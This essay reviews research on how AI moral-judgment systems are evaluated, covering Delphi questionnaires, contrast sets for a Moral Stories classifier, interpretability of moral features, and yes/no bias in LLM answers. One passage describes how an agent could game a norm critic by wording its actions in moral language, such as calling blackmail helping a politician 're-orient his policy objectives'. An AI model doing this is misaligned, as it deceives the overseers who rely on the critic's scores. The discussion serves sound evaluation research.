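Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tried to find out which general principles Delphi had learned from its examples. They point out that some of the evidence from Delphi's builders can't be used to determine this. Delphi rated running over one person to save four as better than running over four people to save one, but almost any moral theory gives the same ranking. To tell a utilitarian from someone who thinks killing is always wrong, one has to ask whether running over one person to save four is acceptable at all.

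They therefore adapted three questionnaires that psychologists use with people. Delphi could only answer "good", "bad" or something in between, so they turned many of the questions into sets of ten short prompts, such as "An action that is socially acceptable can never be wrong", and averaged the results.

On one questionnaire, Delphi's answers gave the most weight to personal rights and freedoms, less to religion and purity, and the least to community. On a second, they rated care and fairness as the most important moral foundations and loyalty as the least. On a third, about utilitarianism, they agreed with every item about giving everyone's welfare equal weight and with none that allowed harming someone for a greater good.

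Fraser and colleagues had predicted that Delphi would resemble young, English-speaking North Americans, and the results mostly fit. However, they compared Delphi with published findings about such groups rather than with the annotators, and some of the datasets include almost no information about who the annotators were. Even if Delphi does reproduce the judgments of young North Americans, the match doesn't settle whether their labels recorded judgments about morals, manners or laws.

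I don't think Delphi's low score for community shows that its verdicts are independent of convention. Some of the community items are about whether social acceptance makes an action right, and Delphi's answers may reject that idea. But Delphi was trained mainly on verdicts about particular acts, and a model's answers can reject the general idea while its worst scores still go to whatever people frown on. People's judgments can be inconsistent in the same way. One can test whether custom affects Delphi's verdicts by varying the custom in a description of an act and checking whether the verdict changes.

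In one part of the questionnaire, Delphi agreed with every statement and every rephrasing, and disagreed with almost every direct negation. The researchers had to add milder denials, such as "Sometimes I can be ashamed of my country's history", to get any differences between the foundations. The scores for that part therefore depend partly on how Delphi handled words like "sometimes" and "rarely".

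### Changing a few words in Moral Stories

Editing the items avoids some of these problems, because the researcher looks at verdicts on acts, not general principles. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, did this for Moral Stories. The dataset's builders had trained a classifier that distinguished its moral actions from its immoral ones with 99.8 per cent accuracy, and Fitzgerald's copy scored 99.55 per cent on the original test. He then built a test set of a kind called a contrast set by making small changes to the first 333 stories. Some of the changes should have altered the verdict and others should not have.

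| Change | Should the verdict change? | Items | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different names or genders | No | 324 | 100% |
| Different norm at the top of the story | No, according to Fitzgerald | 333 | 98% |
| Words such as "behaves morally by" added | No | 227 | 77% |
| Judgment implied by the phrasing | No | 101 | 59% |
| A fact of the story changed | Yes | 188 | 52% |
| Of these, the object of the action | Yes | 23 | 26% |

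Changing three to five words to alter a story's facts reduced accuracy to as low as 51 per cent. In one story, a child hands out cigarettes to her classmates, and Fitzgerald changed them to candy cigarettes. In another, "gaining weight" became "losing weight".

The score of 51 per cent means that the classifier's prediction changed for about half of the edits, not that it was guessing. It got almost every original story right, and each edit reversed the correct answer, so a classifier that ignored the edits would have scored close to zero. Its prediction changed for only six of the 23 edits that replaced an object. It had probably learned that stories about handing out cigarettes are usually immoral, and the word "candy" was rarely enough to change its prediction.

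The result for the norms is more informative about the construct. *Moral Stories* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset, defines a norm as a "moral rule of conduct generally observed by most people", which combines morality with common behaviour. Fitzgerald reversed about 70 of the norms outright, and the classifier gave the same label as before in nearly all of these cases. He counts this as a success because the bad norms didn't lead the classifier to wrong answers. I read it differently, because the labels record only whether an action follows the norm, so reversing the norm should reverse the label too.

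The classifier failed by the dataset's own definition, because it was supposed to measure compliance with the norm at the top of the story and it barely used that norm. This may make it better at detecting wrongness, since helping someone is still good when the stated norm is against it. But if a developer supplied a company's own rules for the classifier to apply, they would make almost no difference to its output.

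The added moral words are a more practical concern. Phrases such as "Sam behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space" produced the wrong verdict for 23 per cent of the items. Fitzgerald points out that an agent could exploit this if it writes the descriptions that the critic scores, for example by describing blackmailing a politician as helping him "re-orient his policy objectives". The figure for implied judgments is harder to interpret, because the added wording can change the facts. Describing clothes as ones that "could have gone to impoverished children" suggests that the person could easily have donated them, so a different verdict may be reasonable.

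Fitzgerald did this work as a four-week project for a course on AI alignment, and he wrote and labelled the edits alone. Some categories are very small, and other people might dispute some of his labels. The classifier is also old, and current models would surely detect more of the edits. But a critic's accuracy on its original test set wouldn't show whether it detects them, because a critic that tracks only legality can score well there.

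### Whether models process morals and manners separately

Contrast sets show which changes to the text alter a verdict. To examine how models arrive at the verdict, Liga and colleagues measured and altered the internal activity of 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. These general language models were not trained on acceptability labels, so the results describe them before a developer turns them into critics.

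Earlier researchers found parts of language models that affect the answer to prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". This prompt is about a moral matter, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally", so a part that affects the answer could be responding to any of the three.

To separate them, the researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three words or word fragments. In one moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child at a playground. In one etiquette pair, a guest greets or avoids the host of a party. Other pairs differ in self-interest, aesthetics or the quality of evidence, and the last group describes good or bad things, such as a harvest, with no judgment of a person.

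Five annotators rated the pairs on these five standards and chose the better version of each, without knowing what each pair was for. The researchers kept a pair if at least four annotators chose the intended version and at least four saw the intended kind of standard, with a further condition on the moral ratings. That left 227 of the 242 pairs: 80 moral, 107 about other norms and 40 descriptive.

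Agreement on which version was better was almost perfect, with an alpha of 0.977. Agreement on which standard each pair involved was lower, at 0.738, although the researchers had written each pair to involve only one.

The models contain hundreds of attention heads, which are components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. To measure what a head contributes, the researchers ran a model on the worse phrase but replaced that head's output with its output for the better phrase. They then recorded how far the model's answer moved from words like "wrong" towards words like "acceptable". Each head's share of the effect on a pair is

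share = |effect of this head| / sum of |effects of all heads|

Using shares matters because nearly every head had a larger raw effect on the moral pairs than on an earlier set of neutral pairs, so raw effects would have made most heads seem specific to moral content.

For each model, the researchers took the ten heads that had seemed most specific to morality on a separate set of pairs. They divided these heads' share on the new moral pairs by their share on the pairs about other norms. If the heads were specific to morality, this ratio would be well above 1. It averaged 1.00 when the prompt ended in "is morally" and 0.90 when it ended in "is". On average, these heads contributed at least as much to verdicts about rudeness, imprudence and bad evidence as to moral verdicts.

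Removing the ten heads confirmed this. With "morally" in the prompt, the removal reduced the models' preference for the better version by 23 per cent on moral pairs and 28 per cent on pairs about other norms. The heads may not be specific to norms. Without "morally", they accounted for the same share of the preference on pairs such as winning or losing a raffle, where something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is in question.

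The researchers also tried 400 short scenarios from ETHICS, half labelled acceptable and half unacceptable. Removing the same ten heads reduced the difference between the models' scores for the two halves by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads. A model can therefore separate much of ETHICS into acceptable and unacceptable using the same components that separate good manners from bad. This fits the remark by the benchmark's builders that the task resembles sentiment prediction, and is another reason not to take a high score as evidence of a specifically moral ability.

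### Features that follow the word "morally"

Liga and colleagues also looked for moral features using sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns, or features, from a large learned collection. Each collection contained dozens of features that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones, which might suggest that the model has a concept of morality.

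Changing the last word of the prompts showed that these features responded mostly to the word "morally" itself. In one small Llama model, their average activity was 0.150 on moral prompts ending in "morally" and 0.007 when the same prompts ended in "typically". On neutral prompts, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the prompts ended in "morally". On the new pairs, a phrase about a harvest produced 70 to 99 per cent as much activity as a moral phrase did, as long as the prompt ended in "morally".

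Researchers may try to validate a norm critic by looking inside it for features that respond to moral prompts but not to neutral ones. If only the moral prompts contain "wrong" or "morally", they will find features that respond to the vocabulary. The comparison has to include prompts that use the same words about a different subject.

### Models can still name the standard

The models still seem able to tell morals from manners. Liga and colleagues gave them a few examples, then asked them to complete "is a matter of" after each phrase. The models gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard for 81 to 92 per cent of the prompts, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five standards.

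This information affects the verdict only a little. In eight of the smaller models, the researchers could alter the internal pattern associated with moral words. Removing it or replacing it with the pattern for another standard weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight, and weakened other verdicts less or not at all.

The models' answers do reflect who is at risk, however. The researchers wrote 23 sets of matching pairs in which the same carelessness endangers either another person or only the agent, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the preference for the better version was clearly stronger when someone else was at risk, and in none was it clearly weaker. A model can therefore use the same heads for every standard and still give the standards different weight.

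For a developer, the most useful result is probably that the models can identify which standard an act violates. A critic could output both the standard and how bad the act seems, and the agent's penalty could depend on both. In the fire example, the critic might rate shouting as bad and classify it as a violation of manners, to which the developer could give a small weight. This would probably be harder for acts that violate several standards at once, such as theft.

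The study has other limits. The phrases were short, the largest model had 14 billion parameters, and the models completed raw text instead of answering in a conversation. When the models had to choose between two options labelled A and B, only about half were affected more by removing the ten heads than by removing any of the random sets. Fine-tuning on acceptability labels might create more specialised components, and repeating the experiment on a trained critic would test this.

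Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that the models represent five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) as distinct directions in their internal activity. They used breaches of social norms as a control, because of Turiel's distinction between morality and convention. The direction for a foundation is the difference between two averages:

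*v* = mean activity on scenarios about the foundation − mean activity on the comparison scenarios

The comparison scenarios are about the other foundations or about social norms.

A direction like this exists for any two groups of sentences, even sentences about dogs and sentences about boats. Yu and colleagues therefore tested whether the directions also separated Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, and found that they did. When they added the directions to the models' activity as the models answered, the answers shifted in the expected way.

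The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Yu and colleagues show that a model's activity contains information about which moral concern is at stake, and that adding more of this information can change the output. Liga and colleagues find the same kind of information, but when a model forms a verdict by itself, they find that it relies mostly on components that serve every standard. A researcher testing whether a critic distinguishes wrongness from bad manners would need both kinds of evidence, since a critic could represent the difference clearly and still give both the same score.

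### Yes, no and the way the question is put

Instead of training a critic, many evaluators now ask a general model whether an action is acceptable and record its "yes" or "no" as its judgment. That answer can depend on the form of the question, as it does with people. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials using 20 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person for others. The trials covered ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations because some models were tested at several reasoning settings.

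The basic method is to ask the same question in two opposite ways, "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" Let *p*₊ be how often the model supports an action when support requires the answer "yes", and *p*₋ how often it supports the action when support requires "no". Then

stance = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

bias = *p*₊ − *p*₋

Suppose a model outputs "yes" 30 per cent of the time to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" Then *p*₊ is 0.3 and *p*₋ is 0.7. The stance is 0, which indicates neither approval nor disapproval, and the bias is −0.4, which indicates a tendency to output "no". An evaluator who asked only the first question would conclude that the model mostly disapproves.

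A preference for "no" could come from the word itself or from its position, because "no" usually comes second. Huang separated the two effects by also changing the order of the options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had the largest overall bias, −0.91, of which −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed last.

Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B revealed another bias. Some models tended to agree with whatever the question proposed, whether it asked about approval or opposition and whichever label meant agreement. Huang found the strongest bias in GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning (+0.42). The same model showed almost no bias in the ordinary yes/no test (−0.08), so an evaluator who only reversed the question and looked at the difference would have missed the problem.

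All 23 configurations had at least one measurable bias, but the amount depends on the item. Huang describes the probability of supporting an action as

*p* = σ((*θ* ± *m*)/*s*)

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, *θ* is how strongly the model favours the action on a separate rating scale, *m* is how far the wording shifts it, and *s* is how gradually its answers change from one side to the other. Suppose *m* and *s* are both 0.2. If the model is undecided, *θ* is 0, and the two wordings give 73 and 27 per cent support. If it strongly favours the action, with *θ* at 0.8, they give 99 and 95 per cent.

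The wording therefore matters a great deal in close cases but little in flagrant ones like kicking a dog. This complicates testing constructs, because an item that distinguishes between them gives a model reasons for either answer and may well leave it close to undecided. If a model calls a rude but life-saving shout "unacceptable", the evaluator can't tell from one question whether the verdict reflects the model's standard or its preference for a word.

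Asking in several balanced forms and averaging the answers helps. Huang also had the models state their decisions without a list of options, and used a second model to record which course they had chosen. These decisions correlated well with the separate ratings (median 0.87). When models from two different families recorded the decisions, they agreed 99.3 per cent of the time. A free answer can also include a reason, such as whether the objection to the shout is to its loudness or its rudeness.
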